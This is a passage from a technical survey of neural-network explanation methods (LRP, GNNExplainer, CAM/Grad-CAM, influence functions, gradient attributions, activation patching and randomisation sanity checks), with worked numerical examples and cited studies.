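To test the rules, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the scores better separated important tokens from unimportant ones. In a question-answering task, they instead checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

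| Method | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews (area) | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7b, questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

Gradient × input and LRP clearly differ on these models, but the new attention rules don't explain every improvement. On a vision transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, an older variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions. AttnLRP, which also used the γ-rule there, scored 6.19.

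A comparison by You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, gave a different ranking. They masked each token in turn, recorded how much the output of a BERT model changed, and correlated those changes with the LRP scores. On short film reviews the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer ones the two were almost equal (0.26 and 0.25). They attribute much of the gap to the softmax rule. When they removed tokens cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews. Masking one token at a time doesn't measure the effects of combinations of tokens, so a low correlation doesn't prove that AttnLRP is unfaithful.

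They also found a more troubling problem, which is that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a program groups a calculation. For example, if the program computes f at (1, 1) as 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2, the sum divides the relevance of 5 into 3 and 2. The first part goes to x1, and the product rule splits the second equally, so x1 gets 4 and x2 gets 1. (Gradient × input gives 5 and 2, which add up to 7 because it counts the joint term in full for both inputs.) If the program instead computes x1·(3 + 2·x2), the product rule first gives 2.5 to x1 and 2.5 to the bracket. Inside the bracket, the constant 3 gets 1.5 and x2 gets 1. The score for x1 is therefore 4 in the first program and 2.5 in the second, though both compute the same function.

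You et al. confirmed the effect with two networks that classified handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and left out softmax, so they computed the same function, but one evaluated (Q·Kᵀ)·V and the other Q·(Kᵀ·V). The correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79. Programmers choose between these orders for speed, and it's hard to see why an explanation should reflect that choice.

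*Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds LRP rules for positional encodings, which represent the order of the tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to language models that also take input other than text.

The AttnLRP software supports a short list of architectures and needs a modified copy of each one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) aims to eliminate this work by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Its rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 architectures, including some that aren't transformers. On four test models, its results were about as good as those of specialized versions.

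LRP has to follow every step of the computation, so it is far from a black-box method, although the paper calls it model-agnostic. It also needs more information than a gradient does. The slope of a + b is 1 with respect to either term, whatever the values of a and b, so gradient software doesn't store them. LRP needs both values to divide the relevance between them, and much of the paper describes how to recover values that the software has discarded.

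Still, the approach weakens the argument that LRP is architecture-specific because it needs many rules. Gradients also need a rule for each operation, namely its derivative, but they are not usually considered architecture-specific, because standard software has long included these rules.

### GNNExplainer

Graph neural networks make predictions about items connected by links. Suppose the bank treats its customers as nodes and the payments between them as edges. In each layer, the network computes a message along every edge, aggregates the messages that reach each node, and updates the node's vector. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) explains a prediction by finding a small set of edges and a few node features that are enough to produce it.

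A graph has far too many possible subsets of edges to test them all. GNNExplainer therefore gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask value, and multiplies the edge by it. It then uses gradient descent to minimize

−log P(predicted class | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + penalties

where A is the table of edges, M holds the adjustable numbers, σ is a sigmoid that keeps the mask values between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and X holds the node features. One penalty keeps the explanation small, and another pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method discards edges with low values. On artificial graphs in which the researchers had planted the patterns that determined the labels, GNNExplainer was up to 43% more accurate than the alternatives. On molecules, it picked out chemically meaningful groups such as NO₂.

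Most of this procedure would also work on other kinds of data. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) gives the general form that many such explainers share, a prediction loss plus a constraint on the mask, and the same formula could be used with a mask over pixels or words. GNNExplainer's mask over node features is ordinary feature masking. Its graph-specific steps are masking edges and considering only the part of the graph from which messages can reach the node being explained, which rules out most of a large graph before the search begins.

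GNNExplainer uses gradients to adjust its mask, so it requires a differentiable network, even though Ying and colleagues argue that gradients suit graphs badly because an edge is either present or absent. While adjusting the mask, it evaluates the network on graphs with fractional edges, which may never have appeared in training. Two networks that give the same output on every real graph could give different outputs on these. For example, if one network multiplies a message by the edge value e and the other by e², they are identical when e is 0 or 1, but at e = 0.5 the first passes on half the message and the second a quarter.

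GNNExplainer can also come close to a generic method. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that if a node's score is the sum of gradient × input over its neighbours, the mask objective without its penalties is lowest when the explanation contains exactly the edges with positive gradient × input. Suppose three neighbours contribute 2, 1 and −1.5. With all three, the score is 1.5 and the predicted probability is about 0.82. Without the third, they rise to 3 and 0.95, so the best explanation omits that edge. This makes sense if the purpose is to find support for the prediction, but a bank employee who sees only the two remaining edges wouldn't know there was evidence against it.

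GraphLIME, which Li and colleagues cite among the methods for graph networks, adapts LIME to graphs by using a node's neighbours as its sample instead of altered inputs. It needs only the graph and the network's outputs, not gradients.

### Degrees of specificity

Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer model-agnostic because it works on any graph network that computes messages, aggregates them and updates nodes. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) uses it as an example of a model-specific method because it works only on graph networks. The two groups agree on which models it accepts and differ only over whether to compare it with other graph methods or with methods in general.

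An intermediate category would cover both descriptions. Speith (2022) reports in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed a "model-class specific" category for methods that work on a family of models. GNNExplainer fits it well, but so do methods for tree ensembles and gradient methods, whose family is all differentiable models. The category is a useful reminder to name the family, but it doesn't show how large the family is.

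There is also no obvious place to stop dividing models by architecture. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort methods for language models by three kinds of transformer: those that mainly analyse text, those that generate it token by token, and those with separate parts for analysing and generating. They place LIME under the first kind based on a study that applied it to BERT, so the placement reflects where researchers have used LIME rather than what it requires.

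Specificity is a matter of degree, since methods range from those that accept all models to those that accept only a single version of one network. A method can also come to accept more models when someone writes more rules for it, as Lee and Millan Arias did for LRP. The three-way scheme works best as a rough scale, with each method's exact requirement stated beside it, such as "needs gradients" or "needs a rule for each operation".

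Permutation importance and gradients depend only on the function a model computes, so they give the same results for both ways of writing f. AttnLRP depends on the steps of the calculation, so its results differ between the two. This is a difference in kind, but it doesn't match the classes in Li and colleagues' survey. The survey puts gradients and LRP together in the differentiable class, although gradients are closer to black-box methods in this respect.

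## Closed-form methods, which derive explanations from the model's equations

A closed-form method derives a formula from the target model's equations. Li and colleagues also require the formula's terms to be interpretable. In mathematics, a closed-form expression, such as the quadratic formula, takes a fixed number of standard operations to evaluate. The alternative is to search for the answer or repeat a step until the result stops changing.

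A formula is not always exact or easy to understand, though the name "closed-form" suggests both. A neural network is an exact formula, but not a readable one. The influence function, which estimates how a training example affected a model, is simple enough to apply by hand in small cases, but its predictions are only approximate.

The function f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 has all three properties. At (1, 1) its terms are 3 and 2, which add up to the output of 5. Multiplying out x1·(3 + 2·x2) gives the same two terms, so this explanation, unlike AttnLRP's, doesn't depend on how a programmer groups the calculation.

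The terms still don't give each input a score, because the 2 depends on both inputs. Without that term, f would be an additive model, in which every input has its own term. Splitting the 2 equally gives scores of 4 and 1, but the analyst chooses that rule, and it doesn't follow from the equation. The terms also depend on the baseline, as scores from altered inputs do. With a baseline of 1 for x2 and u = x2 − 1, the function becomes 5·x1 + 2·x1·u. At (1, 1), u is 0, so the whole output is attributed to x1.

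### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) applies the same kind of algebra to the last layers of an image classifier. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, and each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image the filter responded. Many networks then pass these maps through fully connected layers, which mix all the locations. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used networks with a simpler ending, in which global average pooling reduces each feature map to one number and a linear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

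If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at location (x, y), and w_k is that map's weight for the class, then the class score is

S = Σ_k w_k · Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y) = Σ_{x,y} Σ_k w_k · f_k(x, y)

The second expression only changes the order of the sums. Its inner sum has one value for each location, and these values form the class activation map.

Suppose two feature maps, [1 0; 0 3] and [0 2; 0 0], where the semicolon separates the rows, have weights 2 and −1. The maps sum to 4 and 2, so the class score is 2·4 − 1·2 = 6. The class activation map is 2·[1 0; 0 3] − [0 2; 0 0] = [2 −2; 0 6], which also sums to 6. The bottom right corner contributed most to the class score, and the top right corner lowered it.

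Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, although they call it an average. If the network averages, the score is 1.5, which is the mean of the map instead of the total. They also set the linear layer's constant term to zero, because it has little or no effect on how well the network classifies images.

The map is exact, but only for the cells of a coarse grid, which measured 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 in the networks that Zhou and colleagues built. To show people which part of the photograph mattered, they enlarged the map to the size of the image. No equation supports this step. It treats each cell's value as describing the pixels beneath it, although that value usually depends on a much wider area.

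The map also explains the class score rather than the probability. Softmax computes probabilities from the differences between scores, so a region that adds 3 to every class's score doesn't affect the prediction, even though the map highlights it. Subtracting one class's map from another's fixes this, because the values in the resulting map sum exactly to the logarithm of the odds between the two classes.

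Most networks of the time didn't have the required ending, so Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from several of them and trained the modified versions further. VGGnet's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The maps located objects well. The best network had a localization error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with the objects' positions, even though it was trained only with the objects' names.

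### Grad-CAM and the effect of clipping

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to rebuild the network. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and uses the average of these gradients as the map's weight. It works for any convolutional network through which software can compute gradients. In Li and colleagues' scheme it is a dependence method because it adds an operation to the trained model.

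In the example, raising any cell of the first feature map by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising any cell of the second lowers it by 1. The average slopes are therefore 2 and −1, the same as the weights CAM takes from the linear layer. If the network averages the four cells instead of adding them, each slope is a quarter as large, and Grad-CAM's weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The main text of *Grad-CAM* equates the two sets of weights, while its appendix adds that they differ by a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map for display. A closed-form method and a dependence method can therefore produce the same picture.

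They differ when the network has a more complicated ending. Suppose the score is the product of the two totals, 4·2 = 8. The slope is 2 for each cell of the first map and 4 for each cell of the second, so the weighted map is [2 8; 0 6]. Its entries add up to 16, twice the score, because each feature map receives full credit for their joint effect.

Grad-CAM also replaces the negative values in its map with zeros. In the original example, [2 −2; 0 6] becomes [2 0; 0 6], which adds up to 8 although the score is 6. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and in their tests the localization error rose from about 60% to 75% without this step. But those tests measured how well the map finds an object, and explaining how the network reached its score requires the −2 as well.

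### Influence functions

Influence functions explain a prediction by the training examples that contributed to it. They estimate how the model would have changed if one example had been missing from its training data, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

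Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss R over n examples. At the minimum, the slope of R is zero. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The parameters shift by a small amount Δ to a new minimum, where the slope is again zero:

∇R(θ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

Here L is the loss on a single example, and ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each parameter. For a small shift, ∇R(θ + Δ) is approximately H·Δ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how R curves. Dropping the terms that are smaller still leaves

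Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ)

Removing an example takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the loss on a test case gives the estimated effect on that case:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n)·∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ)

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, and that training has reached the single point where the loss is lowest.

The simplest model that meets these conditions is a mean. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and it minimizes the average of the losses ½(z − θ)². The slope of the loss for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the mean by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

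The formula gives the exact slope of the mean with respect to a value's weight. If the value 10 has weight w and the others have weight 1, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w), and its slope at w = 1 is exactly 1.5. But removing the value takes w from 1 to 0, and the mean doesn't change linearly over that range, so the slope only approximates the effect of removal.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the error by using the curvature of the loss without the removed example. Here the total curvature falls from 4 to 3, so the shift is −6/3 = −2 and the prediction is exact. The correction hardly matters for a mean of many values. With 1,000 values, the ordinary formula underestimates the shift by 0.1%. But in a model with about as many parameters as examples, one example can supply much of the curvature in some direction, however large the dataset is.

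Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on logistic regressions that classified images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. One regression had 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. The ordinary formula usually underestimated the effect of the removals, while the rescaled version stayed close to the results of retraining. So a closed-form formula can be inaccurate even for a convex model, where its assumptions hold.

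The output is easy to understand when the list of influential examples is short. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed 20 children who hadn't been readmitted, so three of the four children left in the training data had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. The cause wasn't apparent from the weights, because 14 other features had larger weights than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

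### Influence functions on large networks

Deep networks break the assumptions behind the formula. Their loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. H is also too large to invert, or even to store, so researchers approximate it. Koh and Liang got encouraging results from a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. It hadn't finished training, and they had to add a constant to H to make it invertible, but predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

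In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence functions for neural networks approximate a different quantity from the effect of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, cites this result and therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

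Retraining is also a noisy standard. Two training runs on the same data give different networks if they start from different random weights or use the examples in a different order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network in which this noise hid the effect of removing a single example, and the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. Averaging over many runs made the effect visible.

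In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples. They note that the influence function has a simple closed form for convex models but none for deep networks, so they compute it by applying the chain rule backwards through every training step. This gives the exact slope, whereas influence functions usually approximate it with a closed-form expression.

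To test it, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

These results don't extend to long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied the method to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. The numbers grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards through 30,518 steps. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than 10^50 over that many steps, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was about 0.2, not distinguishable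 from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the typical correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

Lee and colleagues also found that the pattern for whole types of data, such as worked examples, carried over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, but the ranking of individual pieces of text didn't. An exact influence score can therefore describe a text's effect in one training run accurately without showing what the same text would do in another.

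Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, asked whether high-scoring examples are related to the behaviour in question. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without any sentence that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact. They then took test items that only the first model got right, and looked for the removed sentences among the ten with the highest influence. To focus on the pattern, they ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct version of an item than an incorrect one.

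The best approximation of H was good at finding sentences like "There are few cars", and up to 86% of its top ten sentences showed the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

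The method isn't necessarily wrong to list a sentence that lacks the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other top sentences for grammar were related in such ways. Their test shows that readers of the list shouldn't expect to find the fact or rule itself. Because Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain the model without each listed sentence, they couldn't tell whether those sentences had influenced it.

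### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The trained generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. Researchers want to know which changes to the code alter a recognizable feature, such as the direction a face is turned. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), by Shen and colleagues, introduces SeFa, a method that uses the generator's weights to search for these changes without producing any images.

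SeFa analyzes the linear transformation that a generator first applies to the code. If A is the matrix of weights, moving the code by a step n changes the result by A·n, whatever the code was before. SeFa finds the steps of length 1 that cause the largest change. Suppose A = [2 1; 1 2]. A step that raises both numbers in the code equally produces a change of length 3, while a step that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount produces a change of length 1, so SeFa ranks the first step higher. In general, the steps that cause the largest change are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.

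This calculation is exact for the transformation but not for the picture, since the later layers may amplify a small change or cancel a large one. It also doesn't show what a direction means, so a person has to move the code along it, look at the images and name the direction, for example "age" or "smile".

SeFa is closed-form by the definition in Li and colleagues' survey, and they describe it that way in the text. Their table, however, has only one row for methods that explain GANs, and it lists the relation as dependence. That label suits most of the other methods in the row, and they note in the caption that methods within a row may differ. Comparing SeFa with the closely related GANSpace shows where the closed-form category ends. According to *OptGAN* (2022), both methods amount to principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation. SeFa applies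 it to the weights, whereas GANSpace applies it to a set of latent codes that it must first collect.

### Layers designed for analysis

Some architectures make it easier to derive a useful formula from the weights. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them, so each output is a sum of products of two input entries, and the weights give the coefficient of every product. An ordinary ReLU layer has no single polynomial for all inputs, because different units switch on for different inputs.

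The function f is a bilinear unit if the layer also has a constant input of 1. One linear function is x1 and the other is 3 + 2·x2. Multiplying them gives a coefficient of 3 for x1 and 2 for the pair x1·x2, so an analyst can find the joint effect without running the model. With 1,000 inputs, however, each output has 500,500 coefficients. One way to shorten the list is to find eigenvectors, as in SeFa, and rewrite the output as a weighted sum of squares. For the joint term this gives

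2·x1·x2 = ½·(x1 + x2)² − ½·(x1 − x2)²

At (1, 1), the first square contributes 2 and the second contributes 0. This form is as exact as the original term, but it attributes the effect to the sum of the inputs instead of their product. We can't determine by algebra which description is more helpful.

Depth is a bigger obstacle. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so two layers multiply up to four inputs together, and ten layers multiply up to 1,024. The formula for the whole network is still exact, but nobody could read it. Analysts can still study each layer in terms of its own inputs.

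*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two other designs with this aim. B-cos networks replace each linear transformation with one that responds strongly only when the input points in a similar direction to the weights. For any input, the whole calculation reduces to a single weighted sum, and training pushes the weights in that sum towards the relevant evidence. Researchers have adapted existing language models to this design. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned curve on each connection, which people can plot, and some trained networks simplify to a short equation. But Gao and colleagues report that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks often train unstably and do worse than standard networks as they grow.

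### Why there are few closed-form methods

Li and colleagues list closed-form in only two of the 19 rows of their table, those for CAM and influence functions, and both rows also list dependence. They say closed-form methods are rare because deep networks are difficult to analyse, with closed forms that are hard to understand or even approximate.

A model's equations are always available, even when the model is poorly understood. Closed-form methods work where part of the model has a simple structure. CAM needs a linear last layer, SeFa needs a linear first step, and influence functions need a bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks get much of their ability from stacking nonlinear layers, so only small parts of them have such a structure. Developers can add more of it, but then the explanation starts to look like part of the model's design, which the survey counts as composition.

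The category is also small because the survey classifies gradients as dependence methods, although under its wording they could count as closed-form. The slope of f with respect to x1, 3 + 2·x2, follows directly from the model's equation, and the chain rule gives a similar but much longer formula for any differentiable network. Li and colleagues presumably chose the dependence category because, in practice, software computes the slopes by running an extra operation on the trained network.

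## Dependence methods, which add operations to a trained model

Dependence methods add new operations to a trained model. They are the largest category in the survey by Li and colleagues, appearing in 12 of the 19 rows of their table. The category includes methods based on gradients, altered inputs and counterfactual examples, along with LRP and GNNExplainer.

"Dependence" can mean that a method can't run without a model, or that a different model would lead to a different explanation. The first doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose a program runs the bank's network on an applicant and then prints "income", whatever the network returned. The program needs a network to run, but its explanation would be the same for any network. Some well-known methods seem to have a milder form of this fault, which researchers noticed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers.

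### Gradients

The simplest operation is the gradient. For f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), the gradient and gradient × input are both (5, 2).

In a deep network, the gradient often changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, so a map of it looks noisy. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(x + g_i)

Each g_i is a fresh draw of normal noise with standard deviation σ. The noise doesn't change the average slopes of f, 3 + 2·x2 and 2·x1, because they are linear in the inputs and the noise cancels out. Near a kink, however, it can change the average. A ReLU with a total input of −0.1 has a slope of 0, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to that input switches the ReLU on in about 16% of the copies, which makes the average slope about 0.16. The analyst's choice of σ therefore determines how wide a neighbourhood the explanation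 describes.

A variant called VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of the mean. For f, the variance is 4σ² for both inputs, and it would still be 4σ² if the coefficient 3 were 3,000. So a method built entirely from gradient calculations can fail to reflect the largest term in the model.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

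IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (α, α). The slope for x1 is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and the slope for x2 is 2α, which averages 1, so the scores are (4, 1). They add up to 5, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise.

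Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it between the inputs. If the path first raised x1 to 1 and then x2, the scores would be (3, 2). In the opposite order, they would be (5, 0). Both pairs add up to 5, so the equal split of the joint term comes from the choice of a straight-line path.

Guided backpropagation, from 2014, changes the backward pass by setting to zero any negative slope that arrives at a ReLU. Its pictures are much sharper than ordinary gradient maps. The small ReLU network that illustrated LRP can also serve as an example here, with its output changed to 3·a − b. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, a = x1 + 2·x2 = 4 and b = 2·x1 − x2 = 3, so the output is 9.

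The true slopes are 3 − 2 = 1 for x1 and 6 + 1 = 7 for x2. Guided backpropagation discards the negative slope at b and returns (3, 6). If the weight on b were −100 instead of −1, the true slopes would be −197 and 106, but guided backpropagation would still return (3, 6).

### Removing and changing inputs

Occlusion covers part of an input and measures how much the output changes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace it to a 2014 method that slid grey squares over photographs. The score for input i is

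f(x) − f(x with x_i at its baseline)

On f this gives (5, 2), which counts the joint term twice, as gradient × input does. When inputs can replace each other, occlusion undercounts their effect instead. For example, max(x1, x2) equals 1 at (1, 1) and still equals 1 when either input alone is set to 0, so occlusion scores both inputs 0. Zhang and colleagues note that removing features one at a time misses such interactions, and that Shapley values address this by removing features in groups.

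A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling a refused applicant that an income above $15,000 would have secured the loan. Suppose a system returns "high" when f is at least 4. At (1, 1), f is 5, so the system returns "high". With x2 fixed at 1, f = 5·x1, so the decision changes when x1 falls below 0.8. With x1 fixed at 1, f = 3 + 2·x2, so it changes when x2 falls below 0.5.

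Most algorithms search for the smallest change, and the answer depends on how they measure size. If they count changed features, no answer is better than lowering x1 alone. If they measure straight-line distance, lowering both features to about (0.82, 0.94) is slightly better, because that point is 0.19 away instead of 0.2. Li and colleagues note that researchers use similar methods to create adversarial examples, which are tiny changes that make a model fail. The two uses differ mainly in purpose.

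Chou and colleagues reviewed the model-agnostic algorithms for finding counterfactuals and concluded that none is based on a formal theory of causation, so their explanations may reflect spurious correlations. This is a bigger problem for giving advice than for explaining the model. Anyone can enter an income of $15,001 and see whether the model approves the loan. But an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time with her employer, and if the model uses length of employment, it may reject her again.

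### Activation patching

Activation patching applies the same idea to components inside a network, such as a neuron or one of the attention units in a transformer. It usually involves three runs. The analyst runs the network on a clean input, then on a corrupted input that leads to a different answer. In the third run, the analyst uses the corrupted input again but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If the original answer returns, that component carried information that mattered to the answer.

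For example, a program might compute f as the sum of 3·x1 and 2·x1·x2. With (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, patching the first term into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 3, and patching the second raises it from 0 to 2. The two effects add up to 5.

Another program might compute x1·(3 + 2·x2), where the bracket equals 5 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run. Patching the clean bracket into the corrupted run has no effect, because x1 is still 0. Patching the corrupted bracket into the clean run lowers the output from 5 to 3. An analyst who ran only the first patch could therefore conclude that the bracket doesn't matter.

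Like occlusion, patching can miss a component's contribution when other components can substitute for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, uses the term "overdetermination" for cases in which researchers disable a component and the network's behaviour stays the same because other pathways compensate. Conversely, patching only some directions in a layer's activations can activate a pathway that normally does nothing. The intervention then has a real effect, but one that doesn't explain how the network usually works.

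### Randomising the model

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Julius Adebayo and three colleagues at Google Brain compared explanations of trained networks with explanations of networks whose weights were random. They reported that the two sets were similar, both visually and by rank correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that, for their method, the similarity came from the measurements. They point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network. The workshop paper had also ignored the signs of the scores, so all the other pixels ranked above the black ones in both maps.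 Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they have zeros in the same half of their positions.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison without the black pixels. The correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

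*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the larger study that followed, measured the correlation with and without signs. The researchers randomised the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the test on smaller networks.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
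|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map barely changes |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, so it shares guided backpropagation's problem. The outline appears in the middle row because the methods there multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

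In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradients changed considerably, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no model at all, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it reflects the model.

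### Objections to the tests

The tests assume that correct explanations of a random network and a trained one would look different. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that whether they do depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map for either network might reasonably highlight it.

They therefore designed tasks for which they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test in which digits shared the image with an unrelated shape. The evidence is example maps rather than measurements, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. The method can do this and still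 be unaffected by the weight of −100 in the small network above, because it responds to only some weights.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly in tests that randomised the model. But in tests that covered the highest-scoring parts of photographs with blurred patches, these two methods were much better than gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients at identifying the parts that affected the prediction.

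One reason is that the randomisation test gives noisy maps good scores. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average when the maps are independent noise. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may be part of the reason they passed the test.

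The other reason is that randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful explanation should give the lake no importance either before or after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and makes a positive contribution to a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that the chance of the weaker group contributing more is then about 3% at most. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may hardly change even the output.

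Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified versions of the test. One averages explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs no similarity measure.

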